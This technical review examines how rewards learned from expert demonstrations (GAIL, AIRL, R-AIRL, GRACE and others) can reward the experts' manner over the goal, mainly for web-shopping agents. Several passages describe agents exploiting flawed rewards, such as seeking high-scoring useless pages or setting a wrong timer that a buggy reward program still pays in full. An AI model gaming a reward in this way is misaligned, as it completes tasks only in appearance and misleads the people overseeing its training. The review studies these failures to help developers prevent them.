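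An arm that made the teacher's movements just beside the object would also earn almost as much reward as one that picked it up. In one recorded attempt, the robot put the object on the plate, then grasped it again and took it away. The object was still on the plate at the end in only 58.6% of attempts. Given only single snapshots, a discriminator can't distinguish placing from removing if the arm passes through the same positions in both. But the teacher had only 77.3% success at the end, so the student may have inherited the problem. The evidence comes from one task and one student, and Zhu and Wang didn't test behaviour cloning on the same recordings.

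### From short answers to long trajectories

An agent's trajectory contains many small choices, and their effects on the reward add up. Suppose again that the experts succeed in 95% of runs and the agent in 50%, which gives an odds ratio of 19. Suppose also that independent habits, such as scrolling before clicking, each appear in 60% of the experts' runs and 50% of the agent's. Each habit has an odds ratio of only 1.5, but eight together have a ratio of 1.5⁸, or about 26. A failed run therefore scores higher than a successful one if it shows eight more of the experts' habits.

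With 20 such habits, this happens in about 1% of comparisons between one of the agent's failures and one of its successes, rising to about 14% with 100 habits. These figures assume an ideal discriminator, and they shrink if the agent learns the habits. A real discriminator may do worse, because it needs fewer examples to learn common habits than to learn what counts as success.

Developers could reduce the problem by hiding the route from the judge, as RAL hides the reasoning. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes agent tasks in which tests check the final state of the environment, whatever trajectory the agent took. Developers could give a judge the same kind of information without writing a test for each task. In the shop, the judge would see only the buyer's request and the final order. The menu run and a correct search run would look identical, and the order for three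 units would stand out. This works only if the developer can read the final state and the buyer doesn't care about the route.

Judging a shop order this way resembles Countdown, because finding the product takes many steps but comparing the order with the request takes one. Other agent tasks are more like DeepMath. For example, a model may have to repeat much of the research in a report to judge whether its conclusion is right. Tasks can also resemble the grant abstracts, where the judge can't see the evidence needed to answer the question.

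RARO's critic also needs an expert's answer to the same question during training. For an agent, this means a demonstration of the same task, such as placing the same order from the same shop. The tournament results suggest that a trained critic can later choose between attempts without an expert's answer, but Cai and colleagues tested this on the kind of questions it had trained on. The RAL judge can score an answer without one from an expert, although every training question in the three tasks with checkers had an expert's answer.

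Before training the agent, a developer could test whether correctness is the main difference between its attempts and the experts'. They would label a sample of attempts by hand as successes or failures, then train a discriminator on only the successes. If the discriminator can still easily tell the experts' successes from the agent's, the two differ in manner, and an imitation reward based on the same information is likely to reward the experts' manner.

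## What happens on websites and tasks that no demonstrator visited?

On a website that no demonstrator visited, an agent trained by imitation may choose bad actions, and an imitation reward may give bad actions high scores. Practice can correct the agent's choices if the reward is accurate, but makes them worse if it is not. Agents trained to match experts improve on unfamiliar websites, but there is much less evidence about whether the rewards stay accurate there. The clearest experiments on that question used simulated mazes and robots.

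### Policy failure and reward failure

Suppose the buyer wants two units from a different shop, which has no search bar. The only text box on its home page is for joining a mailing list. An agent that learned from the demonstrators may type the product's name into that box and wait for results. This is a policy failure because the agent's rule for choosing actions doesn't suit the new site.

Suppose the developer then lets the agent practise in the new shop, using a discriminator trained on recordings from the old one. In one attempt the agent goes through the menus and orders two units, and in another it keeps typing the product's name into the mailing-list box. The experts in those recordings typed product names and rarely opened menus, so the discriminator may score the typing higher than the completed order. That would be a reward failure, and further training would make the successful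 behaviour rarer.

Either failure can occur without the other. If the new shop has a task checker, an agent that starts badly can still learn to use the menus. An agent may also order correctly on its first visit, then lose that ability while training on a bad reward. A bad reward can't affect an agent that the developer doesn't train further.

A similarity reward can't score attempts in the new shop, because no expert's action exists for those screens. The bound on task success that Yang and colleagues proved doesn't apply there either, because it assumes that the agent stays on recorded screens. A discriminator can score any page, but on an unfamiliar page its score may depend on irrelevant details, like the block positions that misled the discriminator in Żołna and colleagues' robot experiments.

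### Rewarding states instead of actions

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to learn a reward that developers can reuse after the environment changes. GAIL can't supply one, because its discriminator outputs one half everywhere once the agent matches the experts. Their method, AIRL, builds the agent's own action probabilities into the discriminator:

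D = e^f / (e^f + π(a|s)).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and f is the function the network learns. When the agent matches the experts, D is again one half everywhere, but this now requires f to equal ln π_expert(a|s), so f still contains information about the experts after training ends.

If the reward f can be any function of states and actions, it records the experts' habits. Suppose experts on the old shop's home page search 95% of the time and open a menu 5% of the time. Then f is ln 0.95 = −0.05 for searching and ln 0.05 = −3.00 for opening a menu. If the developer reuses f in the new shop and the network treats the mailing-list box as a search bar, the agent could type into the box 58 times and still lose less reward than by opening the menu once.

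Demonstrations from one environment can't rule out such a reward. Fu and colleagues build on a 1999 result by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who showed that adding γh(s') − h(s) to a reward never changes the best policy. Here s is the current state, s' is the next state, h is any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. If γ is 1, an attempt that visits pages 1, 2 and 3 collects an extra h(2) − h(1) and then h(3) − h(2), which add up to h(3) − h(1). The total added reward therefore depends only on the first and last pages.

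The added terms cause trouble when they depend on actions, because the same action may lead somewhere else in a new environment. Suppose the left button at the old shop's checkout places the order and the right button empties the basket. A reward of +1 for the confirmation page and −1 for an empty basket produces the same behaviour there as +1 for clicking left and −1 for clicking right. If the new shop swaps the buttons, an agent trained on the page reward learns to click right, while an agent trained on the click reward keeps emptying the basket. Fu and colleagues use a similar three-state example to prove that a reward can remain correct under every change in where actions lead only if it depends on the state alone.

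AIRL therefore splits f into two parts:

f(s, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The function g is the reward for being in a state, and h is a learned estimate of the future reward to expect from that state. The last two terms measure progress, since h(s') exceeds h(s) when an action brings the agent closer to its goal. After training, the developer keeps g and discards h. The old shop's home page is promising because it has a search bar, so h can give that page a high value while g rewards the completed order.

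### What the guarantee assumes

The function g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, each action has a predictable result, the experts act optimally apart from some randomness that the theory allows for, and training finds the best possible f. As with other discriminator rewards, the constant matters only if attempts can differ in length.

f must also split into its two parts in only one way. Fu and colleagues count two states as linked if some state can lead to each of them in one step, and they require a chain of links between every pair of states. A checkout in which each page leads only to the next would violate this requirement. g could then reward opening the checkout instead of placing the order, because opening it always leads to an order.

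Most websites satisfy the condition in principle because users can reload a page, and a page that can lead either to itself or to the next page links the two. But demonstrators rarely reload pages, so their recordings may contain too little information to determine the split.

Experts who search out of habit when the menus would work equally well don't fit the assumption that demonstrators behave optimally. The reward that best explains their behaviour may include a bonus for reaching the search-results page, since that page is also a state. The bonus does no harm in a shop without a search bar, because the agent can never earn it there. In a shop with both routes, the agent would still prefer searching.

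The guarantee also doesn't extend to new websites. It allows actions to lead to different states, but it assumes that the states themselves stay the same. A new shop has pages that are new to the reward network, so the network would have to generalise from one shop's confirmation page to another's, which the theory doesn't guarantee.

### Moved walls and disabled legs

Fu and colleagues tested both kinds of failure by learning a reward in one environment, then using it to train a new policy in a changed environment. The experts had trained on the true reward, which the researchers hid from AIRL and otherwise used only for scoring.

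In the first task, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The agent had to go around the left side of a wall in the training maze and around the right side in the test maze. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" had learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives mean scores over five runs, where higher is better:

| What the researchers carried over | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
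|---|---|---|
| GAIL's policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| AIRL reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL reward on states alone | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| True reward, for comparison | −8.45 | 315.5 |

GAIL's policy had performed almost perfectly on the unaltered ant but couldn't move the altered one forwards, which is a policy failure. The reward based on states and actions also failed, even though the agent could practise in the new conditions. This was a reward failure, because in the maze the reward encouraged the agent to take the old path, which was now blocked.

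The state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one in the maze. On the ant, it earned about 41% of the score achieved by training on the true reward. The ant still learned a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs. In small random problems with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant.

Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On half-cheetah, a simulated running task, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version and 1,811 for the expert. On a simulated swimmer, the state-only version scored only slightly lower than the unrestricted one, 136 compared with 139.

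Later results show that a state-only reward makes transfer possible but not reliable. *oIRL* (2020) reports that AIRL scored 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg but −11.6 on an ant with all its legs doubled in length. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a variant that solved the changed maze, with highly variable results, but couldn't relearn walking on an altered ant. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that transfer depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm used while learning the reward. Rewards learned with PPO transferred better than those learned with SAC.

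Demonstrations from several environments can provide information that one environment lacks. If experts order two units whether or not a shop has a search bar, a reward for searching no longer explains all their behaviour. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that rewards can transfer when the demonstrations come from environments with sufficiently different dynamics (the rules for where actions lead). The paper's method first collects demonstrations under each available set of dynamics, then chooses further ones that should most reduce uncertainty about the reward. In the paper's experiments, this greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed. For web agents, it suggests that recording orders in a few shops that work differently may be more useful than recording many more orders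 in one shop.

### Lower rewards away from the demonstrations

AIRL aims for a reward that remains valid in new conditions. Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, instead deliberately lower the reward for behaviour that differs from the demonstrations. Their method uses a successor representation, an estimate of what the experts will encounter from a given point onwards. For a state s and action a, the estimate M satisfies

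M(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γM(s', a'),

where φ is a list of numbers describing the state and action, and s' and a' are the next state and action in the recording. The reward is the length of M as a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Azad and colleagues treat this as a measure of how often the experts visited a state and took that action. The method needs no discriminator or attempts by the agent, so the reward can't shift merely because the agent improves.

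A neural network can give unfamiliar inputs unjustifiably high values. To counter this, Azad and colleagues add random noise to recorded states and actions and train the network to give each altered copy a lower reward. The target is the original reward multiplied by exp(−d/σ²), where d is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ controls how quickly the reward falls with distance.

This distance doesn't measure whether an action works. Suppose σ is 1, typing 3 instead of 2 in the shop counts as a distance of 0.2, and opening a menu instead of searching counts as 3. Under this rule, typing the wrong quantity would earn 82% of the demonstrated action's reward, while opening the menu would earn only 5%.

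In one check, the researchers added noise to expert recordings of a simulated hand moving an object. As the noise increased, the estimated reward fell steeply if training had included the altered copies, but only modestly if it hadn't. Training on altered copies therefore made the reward more sensitive to departures from the demonstrations. The check didn't establish whether the reward could distinguish a harmless departure from one that ruined the task.

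Staying close to the demonstrations worked well on the demonstrated tasks. With one reinforcement learning algorithm, SR-Reward scored 71.0 on stacking cubes, compared with 51.4 for behaviour cloning, and 51.6 on turning a tap, compared with 20.3. The agents learned entirely from recordings.

Azad and colleagues warn that their correction works only near the demonstrations, so rewards far from them can still be too high. They therefore consider the method better suited to learning from recordings than from live practice. The reward will tend to discourage the menus if the new shop closely resembles the old one. In a shop that looks very different, a useless page may receive a high reward, and an agent practising there could learn to seek it out.

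Caution makes sense on a live site, where an unfamiliar click might spend the buyer's money. But when a shop has no familiar route to the product, caution alone doesn't help the agent find a new one.

### Agents on unfamiliar websites

Training on recordings can improve an agent well beyond the recorded websites. Yang and colleagues tested their GUI-Libra agents on a corrected version of Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks that separates unseen tasks, unseen websites and unseen domains (broader subject areas). The table gives step accuracy before and after both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the matching reward:

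| Model size (parameters) | Unseen tasks (%) | Unseen websites (%) | Unseen domains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 24.4 → 42.7 | 18.6 → 40.6 | 27.1 → 44.8 |
| 4 billion | 42.9 → 50.8 | 38.8 → 48.4 | 42.0 → 50.8 |
| 7 billion | 31.6 → 46.3 | 30.4 → 45.5 | 35.6 → 47.6 |
| 8 billion | 44.7 → 51.2 | 41.0 → 47.9 | 45.6 → 52.4 |

The largest model gained 6.9 points on unseen websites and 6.5 on unseen tasks, and the smaller models also gained at least as much on unseen websites as on unseen tasks. The agents therefore learned more than the layouts of particular sites. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. In the 3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning raised the average over the three sets from 23.4% to 32.0%, and reinforcement learning with the matching reward raised it to 42.7%.

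Even on unseen websites, step accuracy counts a valid action as wrong if it differs from the expert's. When the 8-billion-parameter model had four tries at each step, training raised its accuracy on these sites only from 51.0% to 53.6%. The original model could often find the expert's action within four tries, so much of the improvement came from choosing that action more consistently.

Results for complete tasks are more informative. On Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites, the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 19.3% to 28.0%, averaged over two judging models. It rose from 11.0% to 19.3% under one judge and from 27.7% to 36.7% under the other, so the judges differed much more on the success rate than on the gain. Some of these live sites may appear in the training data, which includes Mind2Web recordings.

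The same model's success rate rose from 15.3% to 26.6% on the locally hosted sites of WebArena-Lite-v2, which Yang and colleagues don't list among their training sources. This shows that training with an imitation reward can produce a policy that works better on new sites. It doesn't test the reward itself on new sites, because the reward scored only recorded screens during training.

In *WEASEL*, Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied how the choice of demonstrations affects policy failure. They fine-tuned agents on web demonstrations and tested them on other benchmarks without further training. Their method selects steps from each demonstration by balancing how closely a step's page relates to the goal against how much the selected steps differ from one another. It also trims each page's text to the part around the element the expert used.

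On WebArena-Lite, an agent with 7 billion parameters completed 5.5% of tasks before training and 10.9% after fine-tuning on all 52,000 steps. Fine-tuning on 10,000 steps chosen by Weasel gave 14.5%, while 10,000 random steps with the same trimming gave 9.1%. Weasel chooses steps for both relevance and variety; choosing for relevance alone gave 10.9%, and for variety alone 7.9%. The benchmark has only 165 tasks, so these differences amount to a few tasks each. But Weasel matched or beat fine-tuning on the full set of steps on every benchmark, for all three models trained on this data.

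Training on more demonstrations can make an agent worse on unfamiliar tasks. Fine-tuning a newer 8-billion-parameter model on all the steps lowered its success on the simpler tasks of WorkArena, a benchmark of office work, from 35.2% to 33.3%. Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues attribute such problems partly to training on reasoning written in another model's style. They kept the expert's actions but had the 8-billion-parameter model write its own reasoning for each one before fine-tuning. On WebArena-Lite, this raised success from 17.0% to 21.2% with steps selected by Weasel, and from 16.5% to 18.2% with randomly chosen steps. Since only the reasoning changed, some of the harm came from imitating how the other model wrote it.

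### Learned rewards on unfamiliar websites

Some of the most direct evidence about learned rewards on new sites comes from *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to score each step of a web task, using expert actions as good examples and other models' actions that differed from the expert's as bad ones. Some of those differing actions would also have worked, so they used rules to filter many of them out. The model first turns the instruction into a checklist of broad subgoals, then scores progress on each. In the shop, "find the product" would apply whether the agent used search or menus.

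At each step, the researchers gave the reward model five actions, including the expert's, and counted the attempts in which it ranked the expert's action highest at every step. The 8-billion-parameter version did so in 57.5% of attempts on Mind2Web's unseen tasks, 51.3% on its unseen websites and 85.0% on WebArena. The training sites came from the same pool as Mind2Web's, so some of the "unseen" websites may overlap with them. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (2026), which trains similar reward models on the same demonstration pool, excludes Mind2Web from its tests for this reason.

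Kim and colleagues also tested whether the reward helped an agent finish tasks. On WebArena-Lite, the agent, GPT-4o-mini, proposed several actions at each step, and the reward model helped choose among them. The agent completed 34.55% of tasks this way, 10.9 percentage points more than when GPT-4o-mini also did the scoring. This suggests that a reward learned from demonstrations can remain useful on sites outside its training data.

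Information about where an action leads may improve such rewards. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) gives a reward model a prediction of the next page for each proposed action, and reports that these predictions can help the model rank actions. In the new shop, a prediction that opening the menu leads to the product would count in favour of that action, even if the experts never opened the menu.

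No published experiment appears to have trained an agent by reinforcement learning on new websites with a reward learned from demonstrations on other sites. *OpenWebRL* (2026) trains web agents with a judge that learned from GPT-4.1's assessments of whether attempts succeeded, not how closely they resembled expert behavior. *OpAgent* (2026) reports improved scores on 87 websites outside its training set, but those runs tested the finished agent, not the reward used to train it.

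Using a reward model to choose between proposed actions is also an easier test of it than using it to train the agent. If the model overrates typing into the mailing-list box, the error can do harm only when the agent proposes that action. During reinforcement learning, the same error would make the agent propose that action more and more often.

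## Can reward learning recover the goal and leave out the manner?

Reward learning usually can't separate the goal from the manner using demonstrations alone, because the same recordings can fit both a reward for reaching the experts' goal and a reward for reaching it in the experts' way. It does better with extra information, such as which attempts failed or which screens show a finished task, and can also do better if the developer restricts what the reward may depend on. With all of these methods, some of the manner can still affect the reward.

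### What demonstrations leave undecided

Ng and Russell showed that many rewards fit any given behaviour. If every demonstrator in the online shop searches and orders two units, a reward that gives 1 for ordering two units by any route fits their behaviour. So does a reward that gives 1 for ordering two units by searching and 0 for ordering them through the menus. More recordings of the same kind would fit both rewards equally well.

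Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out when this ambiguity matters. They treat a source of data as a function f that turns a reward into observations, such as the behaviour of an expert who pursues that reward. If f gives the same result for two rewards, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. A second function, g, stands for what the developer wants from the reward, such as the best policy in a particular shop. The data are sufficient for that use if

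f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*),

where R* is the true reward and R′ is any reward the learner might settle on. The ambiguity is therefore harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result.

In the original shop, an agent that searches as well as the experts will order two units under either reward. In a shop without a search bar, the second reward is zero for every order, so the agent has nothing to learn from. The second reward also does harm in the original shop if the agent makes more mistakes when it searches, as in an earlier example.

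Skalse and colleagues also describe an ambiguity that affects new environments. An expert's choice depends on the average reward over the pages an action may lead to, so the reward for a transition that never happens can take any value without affecting that choice. Suppose clicking "Buy" in the old shop always opens the confirmation page. The recordings then fit any reward for clicking "Buy" and landing on a sign-in page. In a new shop where clicking "Buy" can open a sign-in page, an agent might learn to seek out that page.

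Assumptions about the experts can break a tie between rewards, but they may favor the wrong one. Many methods assume that experts choose better actions more often, with some randomness. In one such model, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βA), where A is 0 for the best action and negative for worse ones, and β sets how consistently the expert picks good actions. If searching and browsing are the only options and are equally good, an expert under this model chooses each half the time, so the chance that 20 recordings all show searching is about one in a million. A method based on this model would therefore infer that the experts value searching for its own sake, even if they searched out of habit.

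### Evidence that separates the goal from the route

Two further runs would narrow the choice of reward. In one, a second demonstrator orders two units through the menus. In the other, someone searches as the experts do but orders three, and the developer labels the run as a failure. The table shows how each run bears on four candidate rewards, assuming that the demonstrators behave optimally:

| Candidate reward | Successful menu run | Failed search run |
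|---|---|---|
| Two units by any route | Fits | Fits |
| Two units by searching | Rules it out | Fits |
| Searching, whatever the order | Rules it out | Rules it out |
| Any completed order | Fits | Rules it out |

The failed run included a search and the menu run succeeded without one, so only the first reward fits both. These runs don't settle whether a habit shared by all the successful ones, such as paying by card, is part of the goal.

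One menu run is enough for this logical argument, but a discriminator needs more because its reward depends on how often the experts do something. In the earlier example, where the agent succeeded in 50% of runs and searched in 20%, 5% of the experts' runs used the menus. The odds ratio was still 76 for searching and 19 for success, so a failed search run scored higher than a successful menu run. If half of the experts' runs used the menus, the ratio for searching would drop to 4 and the successful menu run would score higher.

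*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a formal basis for collecting demonstrations in several environments. It builds on an earlier result that, under certain conditions, demonstrations from two or more experts who work in different environments or discount future rewards at different rates determine the reward up to a constant. The paper gives a condition that developers can use to check whether a set of experts is enough, at least in problems small enough to list every state.

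Some methods also learn from labelled failures. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes one, published by Shiarlis and colleagues in 2016, that looks for a policy whose average features resemble those of successful demonstrations and differ from those of failed ones. According to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the failed demonstrations all went through the menus, the method would steer the agent away from menus as well as from wrong quantities.

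*Learning from Failures* (2025) applies a related idea to language models, using pairs of responses that a reward model ranks wrongly or can't separate. These pairs exclude some of the rewards that would otherwise fit. The method requires people or models to have labeled the better response in each pair, and demonstrations alone don't provide those labels.

AIRL's state-only reward and TRAIL's comparison of early frames both rely on assumptions about where the demonstrator's manner appears, and both can fail to remove a preference for searching.

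### Labelling attempts by their answers

Fanconi and colleagues call their relabelling method R-AIRL, for Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning. It puts expert and model writing among both the good and the bad examples. After a warm-up period for the critic, training repeats these steps:

1. The model writes eight attempts at each question.
2. The program labels as positive the expert's solutions and any attempt that reaches the expert's final answer.
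3. It labels as negative the remaining attempts and corrupted copies of the expert's solutions. For school mathematics, the corruptions flip arithmetic signs, alter numbers or swap the final answer with an earlier result.
4. The critic learns to tell positives from negatives, using both new and stored examples.
5. The critic's log-ratio becomes the reward, and GRPO updates the model.

The corrupted copies matter because a critic that misses some mistakes may rely on manner as evidence. Suppose a developer applies the method to the shop with 100 expert runs, all correct, of which 95 use the search bar. The agent also makes 100 runs, half of them correct, and uses the search bar in 20% of both its correct and its wrong runs. Without corrupted copies, searching appears in 70% of the positives (105 of 150) but only 20% of the negatives (10 of 50), so it still predicts a positive label. Adding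 one corrupted copy of each expert run to the negatives raises their share to 70% (105 of 150), and searching no longer predicts the label.

The proportions have to stay balanced as the agent improves. If its success rate rises to 90%, most of the negatives are corrupted expert runs. Searching then appears in 88% of the negatives and 59% of the positives, so the experts' route becomes a sign of failure. A developer could correct this by using fewer corrupted runs.

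The corruptions can also introduce their own manner. Fanconi and colleagues had ChatGPT-5.2 write the false reasoning for two of the three benchmarks (medicine and mixed subjects), so the critic could learn to treat that model's wording as a sign of error.

R-AIRL beat fine-tuning on the expert's solutions in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, counting the best of three versions of the reward in each case. The gains were largest in school mathematics, where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 85.8% of problems with R-AIRL and 70.1% with fine-tuning. A Llama model did worse with R-AIRL on the mixed-subject benchmark, scoring 43.3% against 47.2% with fine-tuning. The version of the reward mattered a great deal, as the Qwen model's accuracy in mathematics was only 38.4% when the critic scored every word fragment instead of only the end.

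A reward for correct final answers did better than R-AIRL in all nine combinations. Since R-AIRL already compares final answers with the expert's, a developer could reward an agent for matching the expert's answer and skip the critic where the expert is reliable and answers are short.

One advantage of the critic is that, once trained, it can score answers to questions no expert has answered. When Fanconi and colleagues had it choose the best of 16 attempts, its choice beat a random one in 26 of 27 settings, by 0.1 to 17.4 percentage points and often by around 3.

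They also tested whether the critic could locate a mistake. They changed one number or operator in a correct solution, left its final answer alone and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With the Llama model, that drop came within one word fragment of the error in 65.8% of cases, about 54 percentage points above chance. Style can't explain this, since the rest of the solution was unchanged. But the critic had trained on similar alterations, so the test doesn't establish that it would find other kinds of mistakes.

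For a computer-using agent, the label would come from comparing the final state of an attempt with that of an expert's run on the same task. The comparison has to ignore incidental details. If the expert chose express delivery without being asked, an exact comparison would count every order with standard delivery as a failure.

### Labelling goal states

Marking the point at which a demonstration has reached its goal takes less work than judging every attempt. Tsurumine and Matsubara (2022), in *Goal-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration for Robotic Cloth Manipulation*, use such marks to train robots from demonstrations that contain mistakes. Their method, GA-GAIL, has two discriminators. One learns to tell the states in demonstrations from those the agent reaches, as in ordinary GAIL. The other learns to tell the labelled goal states from those the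 agent reaches. The reward for arriving in state s is

−ln(1 − D_demo(s)) − ln(1 − D_goal(s)).

Tsurumine and Matsubara tested the method in simulation on an arm that had to reach two targets in turn and a robot that had to move a block. The demonstrations came from partly trained policies that only sometimes reached the goal. The agent outperformed these demonstrations when it used both discriminators. It did poorly without the goal discriminator. It failed to learn without the demonstration discriminator, because nothing guided it towards the goal from far away. They also applied the method to a two-armed robot that turned over a handkerchief and folded clothes.

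The goal discriminator has to keep learning too. In another test, the researchers replaced it with a fixed classifier trained on goal states and 4,500 images from random behaviour. The agent then reached states that the classifier wrongly scored as goals.

We can estimate how much the combined reward still depends on manner. Suppose that every run in the shop visits ten pages, and that the experts order correctly in 95% of runs and search in 95%. The agent again succeeds in 50% of runs and searches in 20%. With ideal discriminators, a correct final page earns about 4.0 more than a wrong one, and 3.0 of this comes from the goal discriminator. But each page on the search route earns 1.7 more than a page on the menu route. The successful menu run therefore scores higher than the failed search run if the routes differ on one or two pages, and lower if they differ on three or more. Under ordinary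 GAIL, the successful menu run scores lower even if the routes differ on only one page.

The goal discriminator also keeps rewarding success as the agent improves. When the agent succeeds as often as the experts, the demonstration discriminator gives no extra reward for a correct order. The goal discriminator still gives 2.4, because all its positive examples show a finished task and most pages the agent visits don't.

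The labelled states can share irrelevant features. If every labelled confirmation page shows the same brand of mug, the discriminator may reward that brand. In Tsurumine and Matsubara's tests, labelling all the goal states gave consistently good results on both tasks. Labelling only the best state worked best on the reaching task and worst on the block task. For an agent that follows varied instructions, the discriminator would also have to receive the request, because a confirmation page for two units is a goal only if the buyer asked for two.

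### Limiting what the reward can measure

A developer can also keep the manner out of the reward by not giving the discriminator any information about it. In PARED, a method by Wiliński and colleagues, the discriminator receives only eight features of each reply, covering helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. It assigns weights to these features, their squares and their pairwise products, so people can see how each feature affects the reward.

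For the shop, a developer could choose features such as whether the product and quantity match the request. With no feature for the route, the menu run and a correct search run would earn the same reward, so the experts' habits could not affect the ranking.

One of the eight features in PARED, length, did reflect manner. In one experiment, Wiliński and colleagues trained the discriminator once and then kept it fixed. It gave length a positive weight, and the model's replies grew during training from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or word fragments), although the demonstrations averaged 532. The discriminator eventually scored the model's replies as more typical of the experts than the experts' own replies.

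The researchers tried two remedies, separately and together. The table shows how often a judging model preferred the result to the original model. All four runs started from the fine-tuned model, which scored 79.0%:

| Features | Fixed discriminator (%) | Retrained discriminator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 58.1 | 85.8 |
| Without length | 83.7 | 84.6 |

Retraining the discriminator as the model changed kept replies to about 648 tokens. Removing length from the discriminator's features worked almost as well, even when the discriminator stayed fixed. This supports leaving out features that describe manner where possible, because the developer then depends less on retraining to correct for them.

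It is less clear how much the demonstrations add once a developer has chosen good features. For comparison, Wiliński and colleagues rewarded the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores instead of using the demonstrations to set the weights. This reached only 73.8% when training started from the same fine-tuned model. With a different model, Gemma, it reached 75.9%, while PARED reached 61.8%.

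To choose features, the developer must also know in advance what counts as success. If the features omit the delivery address, the reward can't penalise an order sent to the wrong place. A feature can also capture manner indirectly. For example, a model that scores helpfulness may give higher scores to replies with a friendly tone or neat formatting.

### Rewards written as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the reward as a short program that people can read and correct. The model first proposes several programs based on some expert trajectories. A search procedure then tests how well each program gives high scores to expert states and low scores to others. It gives the model examples that a program scored wrongly, has the model revise the program, and keeps the best programs for the next round.

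The researchers ran a test on AndroidWorld using 28 recordings of people operating a clock app. Twelve showed someone setting a timer, and the rest showed someone running or pausing a stopwatch. About 800 trajectories from other apps served as negative examples. The resulting programs scored expert states above negative ones on held-out recordings. This is weak evidence that the programs measured success, because a program that only recognised the clock app could have classified most of the examples correctly.

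Sapora and colleagues then used the programs to train a 3-billion-parameter agent on three clock tasks. They conclude that the method can learn useful rewards from recordings of this kind, but they report the result only as a training curve averaged over the tasks.

The program for setting a timer gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab and up to 0.7 more as the first digits match the requested time. When the whole time matches, it gives 100. Apart from the small bonus for the tab, the reward depends on the time displayed, not on how the agent entered it. The recordings alone would not have determined this rule, so the language model probably relied on its general knowledge of what people want when they ask for a timer.

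Because the program is readable, we can also find a mistake in it. It detects the requested time only if the request contains digits, and otherwise defaults to one minute. If a user asked for a timer for "ten minutes", an agent that set it to one minute would earn the full reward.

Writing a reward as code doesn't guarantee that it describes the goal. The researchers also applied GRACE to a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop. The resulting program adds or subtracts reward according to whether numbered sensor readings are positive or negative. Its comments justify these terms by what is typical of the expert or the learner, not by what hopping requires. An agent trained on this program scored about 2,100, close to the 2,212 achieved with the true reward, so rewarding resemblance to the expert worked well on this task.

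GRACE did well on a set of puzzles in which an agent moves through rooms and handles coloured objects. An agent trained with GRACE on all the puzzles together succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for one trained on the true reward and 31% for one trained with GAIL. GRACE used eight demonstrations per puzzle and GAIL used 2,000. But because these puzzles end on success, only the last state of each demonstration counted as a positive example, which in effect gave both methods labels for the goal.

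Some reward programs left out part of the goal. In a puzzle where the agent had to open two doors in a set order, the program often ignored the order. In another puzzle, the program sometimes rewarded the agent for picking up and dropping both objects, without checking where they landed. Sapora and colleagues note that a relevant negative example would easily fix such errors. For the door puzzle, this could be a run that opens both doors in the wrong order.

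### Assuming that the rule for correctness is simple

A short program is one kind of simple rule. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026) study questions with many correct answers, where a demonstrator gives one of them. They prove how much a learner gains by assuming that the rule for correctness is simple.

Existing guarantees for fine-tuning assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small, known set. They therefore require a model of how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers, including wording and style. Joshi and colleagues assume only that the rule that determines which answers are correct belongs to a small, known set. The demonstrator can then choose among the correct answers in any way, however complicated.

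Fine-tuning can fail under this weaker assumption. Suppose R contains two rules. The true rule accepts 101 answers, the false rule accepts 100, and they share only one answer, which the demonstrator always gives. Suppose the learner has one policy for each rule, which picks uniformly at random from the answers that rule accepts. The policy for the false rule gives the demonstrator's answer with probability 1/100, and the policy for the true rule gives it with probability 1/101. Fine-tuning chooses the policy that makes the recorded answers most likely, so it chooses the one for the false rule. The learner is then right 1% of the time, however many demonstrations it receives.

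Joshi and colleagues prove that a different learner can succeed. If the demonstrator is always correct, the learner's error rate after m demonstrations is at most proportional to log|R|/m, where |R| is the number of possible rules. This bound doesn't depend on the number of correct answers. Increasing the number of possible rules from a thousand to a million only doubles the number of demonstrations needed.

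A simple voting scheme illustrates how this is possible. Every rule starts with a weight of 1, and the learner handles each question as follows:

1. It gives the answer accepted by the rules with the largest total weight.
2. It sees the demonstrator's answer and discards every rule that rejects it.
3. It doubles the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the learner's own answer.

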